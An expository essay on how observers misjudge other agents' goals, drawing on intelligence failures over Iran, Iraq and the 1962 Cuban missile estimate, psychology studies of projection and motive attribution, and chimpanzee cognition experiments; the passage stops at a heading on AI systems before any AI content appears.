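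### Crediting the agent with what it lacks

If Ben is sure that Ana is going to work and has understood him, he could also explain her walk by deciding that she knows something he doesn't, perhaps that there is a replacement train at 8:15. He might even follow her to the station and miss the bus himself.

Intelligence analysts at the CIA made a similar inference about the Shah of Iran in 1978. The political scientist Robert Jervis studied their mistakes for the agency, and his study is in the chapter *Failing to See That the Shah Was in Danger* of his book *Why Intelligence Fails*. The analysts believed that the Shah would use force if he thought he was in serious danger of losing control. When the unrest grew and he did not crack down, they took this as evidence that the situation was still under control, as Jervis (2006) recalls in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures*.

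They had assumed that the Shah would do whatever he needed to stay in power and that he could judge the danger, so his restraint seemed to show that there wasn't much danger. But a ruler may also hold back because he has other aims or doubts that force will work. Knorr, one of the CIA's commentators, asked whether American policy had made the Shah feel less able to use the army.

The analysts' belief was also very hard to disprove. If the Shah had used force, he would have done what they expected, and when he didn't, they concluded that he didn't need to. Jervis notes that analysts often don't realise they hold such beliefs. Another commentator, Blee, essentially agreed that fixed assumptions had misled the analysts, but thought Jervis had overstated and oversimplified the point.

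### Iraq's missing weapons

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council barred Iraq from resuming oil exports until it disarmed. By 1995, Iraq was close to bankruptcy. If its government wanted the sanctions lifted and had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, it seemed to have good reason to give inspectors full access. It kept obstructing them, so many observers concluded that it still had weapons.

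Iraq had hidden weapons before. In 1991 it declared only part of its chemical and missile programmes and tried to conceal its nuclear and biological ones completely. When inspectors announced their visits a day in advance, officials could remove materials and return them afterwards. In August 1995, Saddam's son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who had run many of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then released many documents it had been hiding and said it had found them on his farm. It wanted to show goodwill, but the inspectors concluded that Iraq's leaders had been deceiving them.

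According to Time, the CIA later explained that its analysts wrongly believed Saddam was still lying about having these weapons because he had lied about it in the past. The CIA's reviewers wrote in 2006 that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995, and that analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq's behaviour had changed (quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing*, 2012).

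The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Saddam had stocks of these weapons in 2003, although it couldn't rule out a few too minor to matter militarily. It concluded that Iraq had essentially lost its capability in 1991. That July, Saddam ordered Husayn Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. Iraq destroyed them without the inspectors and didn't document it properly, so it later had great difficulty proving that they were gone.

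Poor records help explain why Iraq couldn't satisfy the inspectors, but not why it refused to let them into some places. To explain those refusals, observers needed to consider goals other than ending the sanctions.

One of these goals was to deter Iran, which Saddam and his senior officials considered their main enemy in the region. Saddam believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives during the war of 1980 to 1988. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he kept up the appearance of having such weapons because he didn't want Iran to see how weak Iraq had become. He thought the inspectors' failure to reach a firm conclusion made Iran more cautious.

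Saddam also wanted to protect himself and his government. Before inspections, the leaders of one security service told its directorates to hide anything about the president's family, political prisoners or human rights abuses. Other officials hid evidence of illegal purchases of conventional arms. A former official said that Saddam kept inspectors out of a party headquarters in late 1998 because he was convinced they could pinpoint his location for American bombers. The army also moved equipment to protect it from cruise missiles. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said that the committee that dealt with the inspectors never thought this would look suspicious.

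Leaving out these goals could make an analyst far too confident. Suppose he thinks Iraq is as likely to have stockpiles as not, and that a government with stockpiles would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time. He assumes that a government without them would care only about ending sanctions, and so would obstruct inspectors 10% of the time. Seeing obstruction then makes him 90% sure that Iraq has stockpiles. If he realises that the government might also want to hide its leader's movements and keep Iran guessing, and raises the 10% to 70%, the same obstruction makes him only 56% sure. I have no historical source for these figures, but the overconfidence doesn't depend on their exact values.

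The CIA's review faulted analysts for not looking at events "through an Iraqi prism", according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation that obtained it. National Security Archive (2012) adds that the analysts should have considered how events looked to "a paranoid dictatorship". To such a regime, letting foreigners question scientists or walk through a palace was dangerous even if there were no weapons to find.

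Many observers also saw the lack of evidence of weapons as proof that Iraq was good at hiding them, according to The National Interest's *Understanding Saddam*. An analyst who is certain that Iraq can hide its stockpiles perfectly may ignore a failed search, but he can't treat it as evidence that the stockpiles exist unless searches fail more often when there are weapons than when there are none. Between late November 2002 and mid-March 2003, UN inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Unless concealment was perfect, each inspection that found no stockpile should have made the analyst slightly less confident that Iraq had one.

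Iraqi officials made the same kind of mistake about the Americans. In the autumn of 2002, Saddam asked his ministers what inspectors could discover "when we have nothing". Huwaysh, the minister in charge of military industry, began to wonder whether Iraq really had nothing. He couldn't understand why the United States would threaten Iraq so openly without irrefutable information, so he credited the American government with knowledge it lacked. Saddam also greatly overestimated the CIA's ability to spy, and The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* gives this as one reason he misread American intentions.

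### Doubts about the later account

The Iraq Survey Group relied heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution, some of whom blamed people who had died or fled. The investigators compared the prisoners' statements with captured documents, but Saddam rarely explained his plans, and his generals were unsure what weapons he had. Before December 2002, he had hinted to them that he had something in reserve. When he then told them that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, they were surprised and morale fell.

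The evidence about Iran is particularly thin. Ali Hasan al-Majid, one of Saddam's closest associates, said that Saddam wanted to avoid looking weak and didn't reveal that he was deceiving the world. But Majid also said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, and the investigators found him evasive on most sensitive subjects. No Iraqi decision-maker described Iran as an imminent threat between 1991 and 2003.

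Deterring Iran and protecting Saddam would both have led Iraq to obstruct inspectors, so historians can't tell from the obstruction alone which mattered more. The refusal at the party headquarters fits protecting Saddam better, since he feared for his safety there, but that explanation comes from a single former official.

The analysts were at least partly right about what Saddam wanted, and their main error was about what he already had. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he intended to rebuild his weapons programmes once the sanctions ended. It found no written plan, and inferred this goal partly from his occasional remarks and from what his lieutenants understood him to want.

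Jervis criticises the official inquiries as well as the analysts. He reviewed two American reports and the British one by Lord Butler's committee, and found that political bias and excessive hindsight marred them. He thinks both the inquiries and the original intelligence work failed to test alternative hypotheses.

### Tests and repairs

Ben's best test is to look for something Ana would do differently depending on her goal. The station is ten minutes' walk away, so anyone hoping to catch the 8:05 has to leave by 7:55. If Ana is meeting her friend at 8:15, she can leave at 8:05. If Ben sees her leave at that time, he can rule out catching the 8:05 as her goal without knowing whether she has read the notice.

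An observer can also look for things the agent should be doing if the observer is right. A former Iraqi officer listed the preparations he would have expected before a chemical attack, based on the war with Iran. For example, artillery would have moved to special handling points, and troops would have been warned to put on protective gear. He knew of no such preparations in his area in 2003. Saddam had kept chemical weapons under separate control in the past, so their absence from ordinary army plans would have proved little in peacetime, but it was harder to explain when an invasion was imminent.

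PBS (2004) reports that Duelfer saw Iraq's decision to let inspectors in before the war as a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles. A government with large stockpiles would have had more to lose by letting inspectors in. But Iraq was also facing an invasion, so it might have let them in even if it had weapons it thought it could hide.

When someone changes an agent's payoffs to find out what it wants, a common difficulty is that a large change can lead to the same choice whatever the goal. If Ben assumes Ana is going to work and offers her a lift to her office, she will probably accept if he is right and decline if she is going to the café to meet her friend. A refusal would count against his assumption, though it wouldn't show him what she wants. If he instead pays her enough to take the bus that its value to her rises by 20, she will almost certainly take it if she is going to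 work and will take it with 99% probability if she is meeting her friend, so he learns almost nothing from her choice.

If Ben suspects that Ana doesn't know something, such as that the train isn't running, he can tell her. Before Ben speaks, an observer who has the café on his list of possible destinations gives it a probability of 45%. If she walks on after hearing the news, that probability rises to 99%, and if she turns back, he can be more than 99% sure that she was going to work. The test is less reliable if she distrusts Ben or if the news changes her plans. For example, she might have been going to work but decide to take the morning off when she hears about the train.

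Governments find this test harder to use because their opponents often don't believe them. Iraq submitted a new declaration about its weapons in December 2002, but it had a long record of false ones and couldn't document everything it had destroyed.

Keeping several possible goals in mind helps at every stage, but only if someone takes the alternatives seriously. Organisations sometimes appoint a "red team" to argue against the accepted view. Jervis notes that Israeli intelligence had one that failed to persuade, and he cites research that casts doubt on the method.

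He also doubts that harder questions would have changed the CIA's view of Iraq much. Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets* quotes him calling the agency's interpretation of Saddam's motives and behaviour "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives". The reviewer thinks the agency's failure was to present its conclusion with too much certainty. An analyst who had kept considering Saddam's other possible goals might still have thought that Iraq probably had weapons, but would have had less reason to call the case a "slam dunk", as the CIA's director, George Tenet, did.

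## Mistakes people make about one another's goals

Ben's mistakes about Ana came from what he happened to know or overlook on a particular morning. Psychologists have looked for mistakes about goals that many people make in the same direction. They usually ask some people what they want or would do, ask others to predict the answers, and compare the two. When the predictions don't match the answers, the people predicting may have misjudged the others, or the people answering may have misdescribed themselves.

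### Self-interest and pay

In 1998, the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported five studies of how strongly people think self-interest drives others. In one, students said whether they would give blood, with and without a payment of $15, and estimated how many of their fellow students would. Of the students, 73% said they would give blood for the money and 63% said they would for nothing. They estimated that 62% of their fellow students would do it for the money and 33% for nothing. They therefore thought the payment would nearly double the number of donors, though it made little difference to their own answers. In other studies in the series, people also overestimated how much smokers and non-smokers disagree about restrictions on smoking.

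Nobody in the blood study gave blood, and far fewer than 63% of people do so without being paid in ordinary life, so the students may have judged their peers correctly and overestimated their own willingness. The smoking study is less open to this objection because it asked about opinions, not about what people would do. In 2021, Cameron Brick and colleagues published two replications in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, having registered their methods and analyses in advance. Both gave the same result as the original.

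Chip Heath found a similar pattern in beliefs about work. In a 1999 paper, he described a survey of about 500 people preparing to apply to law school. 64% said they wanted to be lawyers because the law interested them, but only 12% thought this was true of their peers, and 62% thought their peers were motivated by money. Heath also had business students predict how customer service staff at Citibank would rank features of their jobs. The students ranked pay higher and learning new things lower than the staff did.

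The would-be lawyers were one another's peers, so they can't all have been right. Self-flattery may be part of the explanation, since "the law fascinates me" sounds better than "I want a large salary", but it can't be the whole explanation. In 2004, Sanford DeVoe and Sheena Iyengar compared managers and employees of one global company in several regions. Employees everywhere said they cared more about the work itself than about external rewards. North American managers thought their employees cared more about external rewards, Asian managers thought the two mattered about equally to their employees, and Latin American managers agreed with what the employees said. If the employees were merely flattering themselves, it is hard to see why managers in one region would agree with them and managers in another would not.

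Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, suggests why experience doesn't correct the error. He proposes that people in Western cultures follow a norm that self-interest is, and ought to be, a powerful motive, so they act and speak as though they care more about their material interests than they do. For example, John Holmes, Miller and Melvin Lerner found in 2002 that people gave more to a charity when it offered them a candle in return, as if the candle gave them an excuse. Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, describes the belief behind Miller's norm as a widely accepted but "pseudo-scientific" folk theory.

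If Miller is right, an observer can't rely on what people say about why they did something. A donor who says she wanted the candle might have said so even if she had another reason. Miller's theory also makes Heath's results a little harder to interpret. Heath's would-be lawyers readily said they were interested in the law for its own sake, although Miller's norm should have led them to mention money. The norm may influence what people say about giving to charity more than what they say about their careers.

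### Love and hate in conflicts

People in conflict also misjudge what the other side is fighting for. Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges reported five studies of this in 2014, with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Participants rated how much each side was motivated by love of its own group and by hatred of the other. On average, they said that love motivated their own side more than hate did, and that the reverse was true of the other side. Waytz and colleagues called this the motive attribution asymmetry. Israelis who showed it more strongly were also less inclined to think that the conflict could end in a settlement.

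The two sides' answers contradict each other, so at least one side must be wrong about each group. The ratings alone don't show, for example, whether Democrats are too harsh about Republicans or Republicans are too generous about themselves.

Experiments that measure what people do to each other's groups are more informative. *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* describes one study of games between football fans and a second between supporters of political parties. In the original game, players could keep what they were given, put it into a pool that helped only their own group (counted as love of that group), or put it into a pool that also harmed the other group (counted as hatred of the other group). In a variant, players chose whether to help both groups or deny the help to the other group. The football fans faced supporters of their own club,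 a club with no special rivalry, or a historic rival.

Earlier research had suggested that people take part in group conflicts mainly out of love for their own group. These experiments showed that hatred of the other group can matter too, depending on how hostile the groups are, whether the choice is to do harm or withhold a benefit, and whether people see the conflict as a moral one. An observer who always explains an enemy's actions by hatred will often be wrong, but it would also be a mistake to always explain them by love for their own group.

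A credible guarantee of safety should make the other side attack less if it attacks mainly to protect its own people, but should make little difference if it attacks because it hates its opponents. Someone who is sure that the other side attacks out of hate has no reason to offer the guarantee, and so never sees how it would have responded. Similarly, while the railway was closed, nothing that happened could show Ben that Ana liked the view from the bus.

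In their last study, Waytz and colleagues offered Democrats and Republicans money for accurate ratings of the other party's motives, and the asymmetry shrank, though it's unclear why. The money may have made people think harder about the other party. Or they may have known all along that the other party wasn't driven mainly by hatred, but used the rating to express their dislike when they weren't paid to be accurate. If so, their unpaid ratings were less accurate than their beliefs.

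Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, surveyed Republicans and Democrats to find out who shows the asymmetry, once in the first study and over time in the second. People who felt more threatened rated the other party's motives more negatively but didn't rate their own party any differently. This was unexpected, because earlier research had mostly linked threat to a better opinion of one's own group. Surveys of this kind can't establish whether the feeling of threat or the negative view of the other party comes first, and someone who thinks the other party acts from hatred has good reason to feel threatened by it.

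### Reading harm as intended

People can make a similar mistake about someone they have never met. In a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Kenneth Dodge, boys were working on a puzzle for a prize when another boy, whom they could hear but not see, spoiled it. A recording made the damage sound deliberate or accidental, or left the other boy's intention unclear. Aggressive and non-aggressive boys reacted alike when the intention was clear. When it was unclear, the aggressive boys tended to react as if the other boy had spoiled the puzzle on purpose.

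Psychologists call this tendency hostile attribution bias. Most later studies have used stories rather than real puzzles. For example, a child hears a story in which a classmate spills milk on her, and says whether he meant to. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Rogier Verhoef and colleagues combined 111 studies with 29,272 children and found that those who saw more hostile intent were modestly more aggressive, by about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one child at random from a group that sees more hostility and one from a group that sees less, the first would be more aggressive about 59% of the time. The link was stronger in studies that put children in emotionally engaging situations, such as a staged provocation.

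In 2015, Dodge and colleagues found the same link within individual children. They gave 1,299 children, from twelve groups in nine countries, ten stories about ambiguous provocations. In every group, a child was more likely to say they would retaliate in the stories where they thought the other child meant harm. Because the study compared each child's responses across stories, the link can't be explained by some children simply being both suspicious and aggressive. However, the study relied on what children said they would do.

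These studies show that aggressive children attribute hostile goals more often, but not that they are wrong to do so. A boy whose classmates often knock into him on purpose has more reason to suspect the next knock than a boy whose classmates don't. In the staged experiments, researchers know what the other child intended because they wrote the script, but the boy has to rely on expectations he formed elsewhere. If he retaliates against accidents, his classmates may start to dislike him and knock into him on purpose. His earlier mistakes would then have helped make his suspicion accurate.

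### Expecting others to want what we want

People also tend to assume that others share their goals and preferences, which psychologists call projection. In *Theory of mind on demand* (Roth and Marsella, 2026), 40 adults in the United Kingdom gave examples of what various people believe and want, and explained their answers. One said that children want to steal sweets from the fridge, because "I had this goal as a child." The exploratory study did not check whether such answers were right.

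The best-known research on projection is a 1977 paper by Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House. In one study, an experimenter asked Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sign that said "Eat at Joe's". Students who agreed thought that 62% of others would too, while those who refused thought that only 33% would agree. Ross and colleagues called this the false consensus effect. Students also drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who chose differently from them than about someone who chose the same. In 1985, Brian Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests of the false consensus effect and found it reliable and moderate in size.

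The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 to the word "false". Someone's own choice is evidence about what people choose, because she is a person too. Suppose a student has no idea how many others would wear the sign, so that every percentage from 0 to 100 seems equally likely to her. If she then learns that k out of n people agreed, Bayes' rule gives her an estimate of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

for the share of all students who would agree. Her own choice is a sample of one. If she is willing, her estimate should be 2/3, or 67%, and if she isn't, it should be 1/3, or 33%. The real students' estimates of 62% and 33% were slightly closer together than that. A difference between the two groups therefore doesn't show that either of them reasoned badly.

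To show that people project too much, researchers have to give them other evidence and see how much they still rely on their own choices. If the student already knows what 20 others chose, her own choice should move her estimate by only 1/23, or about 4 percentage points. In 1994, Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement reported that people give their own answer more weight than that of a randomly chosen person, even after the bias is explained to them. This is an error because a stranger's answer is just as useful as one's own for estimating what strangers think.

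Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel got a different result in 2000 when they showed people the choices of several others and paid them for accurate estimates. Participants no longer gave their own choices excess weight. In a later experiment, participants had to make a small effort to find out what the others had chosen. Many didn't, and the effect returned. People may therefore rely on themselves mainly because their own preferences are the easiest evidence to get.

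Too little projection can also make predictions worse. Stephen Hoch reported in 1987 that many of his participants would have predicted other people's opinions more accurately if they had relied more on their own. How much someone should rely on himself depends on how similar he is to the person he is predicting. Suppose Ben knows how much people mind walking on ice on average, and wants to predict how much Ana minds it. Let r be the correlation between how much two people like Ben and Ana mind it, and scale the error so that guessing the average gives an expected squared error of 1. Guessing that Ana minds it exactly as much as he does gives an error of 2(1 − r). The best guess moves a fraction r of the way from the average to his own dislike, which gives an error of 1 − r².

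| Similarity (r) | Guess the average | Assume she is like him | Move part of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

Complete projection is more accurate than guessing the average only when r is above 0.5. If the other person is picked at random from a population he knows well, r is zero, and he learns nothing more from his own dislike of ice. If he doesn't know the average, he should rely on his own preference more, for the reason Dawes gave.

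Projection misleads more when the observer's preference depends on something the agent doesn't share. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. People who had just exercised were more likely than people about to exercise to say that the hikers would suffer more from thirst than from hunger. Their own thirst came from exercising, so it was no evidence about the hikers. Projection also misleads when the observer ignores better evidence, for example if Ben has often seen Ana enjoy walking on ice but still predicts her choice from his own preference.

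The blood donation study shows how people can both project their own goals onto others and think others greedier than themselves. Students who were willing to give blood for nothing could expect more of their peers to be willing than the unwilling students did, even if both groups' estimates were far too low. Both can happen because projection concerns how observers' estimates differ from one another, while the error about self-interest concerns how far their average estimate is from the truth.

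### The estimate of September 1962

Governments have experts who study one foreign leadership for years, and that experience should protect the experts from simple projection. In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships carried large quantities of arms to Cuba, where Fidel Castro's Communist government feared an American invasion. The CIA's Board of National Estimates, headed by Sherman Kent, had to judge what Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev intended.

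The board answered with Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, which the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved on 19 September. In the conclusions of CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), the analysts judged that the Soviet leaders' main goal was to keep Castro in power. They thought the Soviets valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and hoped to deter an American attack by strengthening Cuba's defences and threatening to retaliate. They also wrote that the Soviets "evidently recognize" that an offensive base might provoke the intervention they were trying to prevent.

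The analysts based their prediction on this goal and this knowledge. They accepted that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but they thought that putting them there would go against Soviet practice so far and show a far greater willingness to take risks. They considered a submarine base more likely than missiles, though even that seemed out of character. A State Department *Editorial Note* quotes a similar estimate from January 1962, which held that Soviet bases in the Caribbean were unlikely because their value to the Soviets would probably not outweigh the risks.

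On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed missile sites under construction. CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* calls the estimate one of the greatest "estimative blunders" in the history of American intelligence.

The CIA's own director, John McCone, had expected the ballistic missiles. He was on his honeymoon in France when photographs taken on 29 August showed that the Soviets were building anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba. In cables home, summarised in another State Department *Editorial Note*, he argued that such expensive defences made sense only if they were there to hide something, such as ballistic missiles. The analysts replied that there were more reasonable explanations.

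Anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba were a poor guide to Khrushchev's intentions because he would have needed them whether he planned only to defend the island or also to install long-range missiles there. They could protect Castro from an air attack, and they could keep American planes from seeing what arrived next. A CIA memorandum of 13 September, reproduced in CIA's *Prelude to Crisis*, had the same problem in its assessment of another site, at Banes on the coast. The equipment there suggested short-range anti-ship missiles. The memorandum supported this reading by noting that Cuba had apparently received no long-range weapons so far, which suggested that Soviet policy was only to defend the island. But someone planning to install long-range missiles would also have sent the defences first.

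The analysts did think of a better test. On 11 September they replied to McCone that refugees and travellers were bringing out so much information that Cuba was "leaking like a sieve". A sudden crackdown on refugees and legal traffic would therefore be a strong sign that the Soviets wanted to build up further in secret. The next day, McCone learned by cable that Castro had imposed strict censorship and that Western news agencies had lost touch with their correspondents. But censoring the press is different from stopping refugees, and governments do it for many reasons. The test also depended on Khrushchev sealing the island before he brought in missiles. He brought them in without sealing it, and by late September a few people in Cuba had reported seeing them.

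McCone objected to the estimate's conclusions on 20 September. In the State Department's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, which contains his reply despite its title, he suggested that the Soviets had another goal. A base in Cuba would give them an "important and effective trading position" in other disputes, and they might take an unexpected risk to get it.

### What Khrushchev wanted

Historians have since learned much more about Khrushchev's aims, and the analysts were partly right about them. Smith (2007), citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, writes in *The Perils of Analysis* that Khrushchev was very worried about losing Cuba to an American invasion. The missiles' strategic value seems to have been a secondary motive. Khrushchev calculated that once the missiles were ready to fire, the United States would not dare to act, even after discovering them.

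Other accounts give the secondary motives more weight. According to *Nuclear Folly*, The American Scholar's review of Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis, Khrushchev wanted both to protect Castro and to correct a nuclear imbalance that heavily favored the United States. In an interview with HistoryNet, a researcher who had read the minutes of Khrushchev's meeting with the West German ambassador argues that Khrushchev meant to reveal his strength in November and bargain over Berlin, Laos and nuclear testing, which is close to McCone's "trading position".

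These accounts may never fully agree. A CIA staff study (1964) warned that nearly every question about Soviet motives in the affair allowed two or more opinions. Soviet military documents released in 2022 haven't settled the matter, although the Wilson Center reports that the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok used them and found that the operation was far from meticulously planned.

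The analysts were right that Khrushchev wanted to protect Castro, which was probably his most important goal, but they still predicted the wrong action. They thought missiles would endanger Castro and didn't realize that Khrushchev believed the opposite.

### Kent's defence

Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, accepted that the estimate was wrong but denied that the analysts had reasoned badly. The CIA's inspector general found that eight of more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba could be linked to the missiles. Kent thought at most two or three of these should have made analysts stop and think, and none arrived before 19 September. Aerial photographs had repeatedly shown that other reports from the ground were wrong.

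Kent explained that the analysts filled the gap by considering how cautiously Soviet leaders had acted in earlier crises and how angry Americans were about a Communist Cuba, and by assuming the Soviets knew about this anger. Generally, he wrote, a foreign leader will act as expected if he is in his right mind, has to discuss his decisions with advisers, respects his country's established interests and is well informed. When one of these conditions fails, the analyst will probably misjudge him. Kent concluded that the analysts missed the decision because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

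Kent even saw the outcome as a kind of confirmation. The analysts had correctly believed that the United States would not tolerate the missiles. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them on 28 October, and Kent took this to mean that Khrushchev had realised his error.

This part of the defence doesn't work, because the analysts had to predict what Khrushchev would try to do, and that depended on what he believed about the Americans, whether or not he was right. Being right about the American reaction shows only that the analysts understood their own country. It also isn't clear how badly Khrushchev had misjudged the Americans. As part of the settlement, President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev had come close to a nuclear war and suffered a public humiliation, but Castro stayed in power.

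Smith accuses the analysts of mirror imaging, which means assuming that other people have goals like one's own and reason from them in the same way. He writes that their model of Khrushchev was essentially a Western leader who spoke Russian and understood American public opinion. Kent had already heard the complaint that his analysts should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes, and it annoyed him. He compared it to telling pastry cooks how useful they would find flour, since his experts had tried to reason like the Soviet leaders. He also doubted that a team playing the enemy would do better. He described one team, which included some former Communists, that produced perfect Marxist solutions no real Soviet leader would have considered.

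The charge is only partly fair. The analysts assumed that Khrushchev shared their knowledge of the American mood and their view of the risk, but they did not think he shared their goals, since no American official wanted to keep Castro in power. Ben made a similar mistake when he assumed that Ana had read the notice because he had, as did an Iraqi minister who assumed that Washington must know something about Iraq's weapons.

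A rough calculation shows how much depended on these assumptions. Suppose failure would cost Khrushchev 8. If he only wants to protect Castro, and thinks ordinary weapons would do that nearly as well, success with the missiles adds only 2. If he thinks they would protect Castro much better, or also wants to improve the nuclear balance and his position over Berlin, success might add 8. The figures are invented, and each entry is the expected value of sending the missiles:

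| | He thinks success is 20% likely | He thinks success is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Success is worth 2 | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| Success is worth 8 | −4.8 | +1.6 |

With these figures, Khrushchev sends the missiles only if he both has more to gain than the analysts supposed and thinks success more likely than they would. Kent's explanation concerns only how likely Khrushchev thought success was (the columns). McCone's objection of 20 September concerned how much Khrushchev had to gain (the rows), since McCone thought a better bargaining position would be worth an unexpected risk to him. An analyst who corrected only one of these assumptions would still have predicted that Khrushchev would not send the missiles.

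Kent comes close to admitting an error in the rows when he says the analysts "did not go on to argue" that long-range missiles might strengthen the deterrent still further. They could have made that argument without a secret report or any insight into an erratic mind. They had already written that the Soviets wanted to deter an invasion, and nuclear missiles are meant to deter. The analysts only had to ask how an American president would act once the missiles were ready to fire, as Khrushchev seems to have done.

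Kent has a better case about the knowledge he attributed to Khrushchev, but it weakens his claim that no method could have helped. He suggests that Khrushchev might have thought American resolve was weakening because the United States had accepted the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion, the Berlin Wall and setbacks in Laos. He also wonders whether Moscow ignored its ambassador in Washington because it trusted stolen documents more than open reporting. Smith replies that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive, not weak. Either belief could have led Khrushchev to the same decision. He might have expected a weak United States to tolerate the missiles, or seen them as the only way to stop an imminent American invasion.

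Kent offered these possibilities in 1964. All the events he mentions had happened before the estimate, so the analysts could have asked in September 1962 whether Khrushchev understood the American mood. Smith finds no sign in Kent's article that anyone did. Smith thinks stating the assumption openly would have alerted readers to how much depended on it, and might have led Washington to make its feelings clearer to Moscow.

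A clearer warning might have come too late. A CIA review from November 1962, held by the National Security Archive, concluded that Soviet preparations must have been under way since the spring. Investigators later found only one trace from that period, a personal message, intercepted on 11 April, to a Russian in Cuba who had worked at a missile test range. Absher, who helped draft the estimates on Cuba, points out that an adversary may also refuse to believe a warning.

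Kent was right that analysts should not simply have expected the worst. Officials who hear constant warnings stop listening, or panic. McCone was right in this one case, but a director who always suspected hidden missiles would have been wrong about many other countries. Still, the analysts could have taken a position between predicting missiles and dismissing them. They could have written that missiles were unlikely as long as Khrushchev expected the Americans to respond with force, and that they had little evidence about what he expected.

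## Mistaken goals in the study of animals and AI systems

Historians could eventually read some of what Khrushchev had told other people about his aims, but researchers who study animals never get such a record. To test what an animal knows, they have to assume that it wants a particular thing. If they are wrong, the animal may fail the test even if it has the knowledge they are testing for.

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze once a day. Rats that found food at the end made fewer wrong turns each day. Rats that found nothing improved much less, so an observer who thought they were trying to reach the end would have concluded that they hadn't learned the way. On the eleventh day, the experimenters began leaving food for some of the rats that had found nothing. A day later, those rats made about as few errors as the ones that had found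 food from the start. They had already learned the layout by wandering through the maze, but had no reason to use it until there was food.

### Chimpanzees and the helpful human

Psychologists often use an object-choice task to test what chimpanzees understand about other minds. A person hides food in one of two containers, without letting the chimpanzee see which, and then points to the right one. Children can choose correctly early in their second year. In many studies, chimpanzees chose correctly only about half the time, as they would by guessing. In 1996, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy also reported that young chimpanzees begged for food as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see them. Chimpanzees seemed not to understand what people can see.

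That conclusion assumes that a chimpanzee is looking for help and expects people to give it. Suppose one chooses correctly in 10 trials out of 20. An experimenter who thinks a chimpanzee that understood would be right 90% of the time will calculate that this result is about 27,000 times as probable if it doesn't understand. But a chimpanzee could see which container the person is pointing at and have no idea that she is trying to help. It would then guess, just as a chimpanzee that understands nothing would. The result is equally probable for both, and more trials of the same kind won't distinguish them.

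In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues had chimpanzees compete for food, with nobody helping. The researchers put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. If a subordinate goes for food that a dominant can see, the dominant will probably take it. The subordinates preferred the hidden piece, even when a head start forced them to choose before seeing where the dominant was going. The preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent. The chimpanzees seemed to know what their rival could see, and they used this knowledge to get food.

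These experiments differed from the pointing studies in many ways besides the rivalry, so Hare and Tomasello compared cooperation and competition more directly in 2004. In one version of the object-choice task, a person pointed helpfully to the container with the food. In the other, a person who had already behaved as a rival reached for that container but couldn't get to it. The chimpanzees found the food more reliably when they were competing. They also did better under competition in a second task that required them to tell two locations apart.

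One explanation is that chimpanzees may do better in the second task because they try harder when somebody else might take the food. Tomasello has stressed how they interpret the other person's goal. A chimpanzee that sees someone straining towards a container can infer that she wants what is inside. But to use a helpful point, it has to realise that she wants it to know where the food is, which is a strange goal to attribute to anyone if other chimpanzees rarely give food away. On this explanation, the low scores show that chimpanzees have trouble understanding helpfulness rather than seeing or wanting in general.

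A reaching hand also looks different from a pointing one. Esther Herrmann and Tomasello controlled for this in 2006 by having a person forbid the apes to take the food, using a gesture much like the one she used to show them where it was. The apes still did better when she forbade them. Other work suggests the pointing task is a poor test for more ordinary reasons. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call found in 2009 that apes followed pointing better when the containers were further apart, possibly because they paid more attention. Apes raised in close contact with people also tend to do better.

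Povinelli doubts that even the competition experiments show an understanding of seeing. A subordinate could have learned to avoid food that lies in front of a dominant's face, without any idea of what the dominant sees. In 2002, he and Maria Karin-D'Arcy repeated the experiment and did not find that subordinates went first for the hidden food. Juliane Bräuer and colleagues did find it in 2007. They thought the two pieces of food had been too close together in the 2002 experiment, so the animals had little reason to choose carefully. If so, the researchers had again misjudged the animals' motivation.

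The competition results show that chimpanzees' failure to use a helper's cue was weak evidence of ignorance, because the same animals could use similar information when they had a different reason to. This also differs from a case where knowledge serves only one purpose, since the chimpanzees were trying to get food both times. The results don't settle how chimpanzees represent what others see.

### The coin at the end of the level

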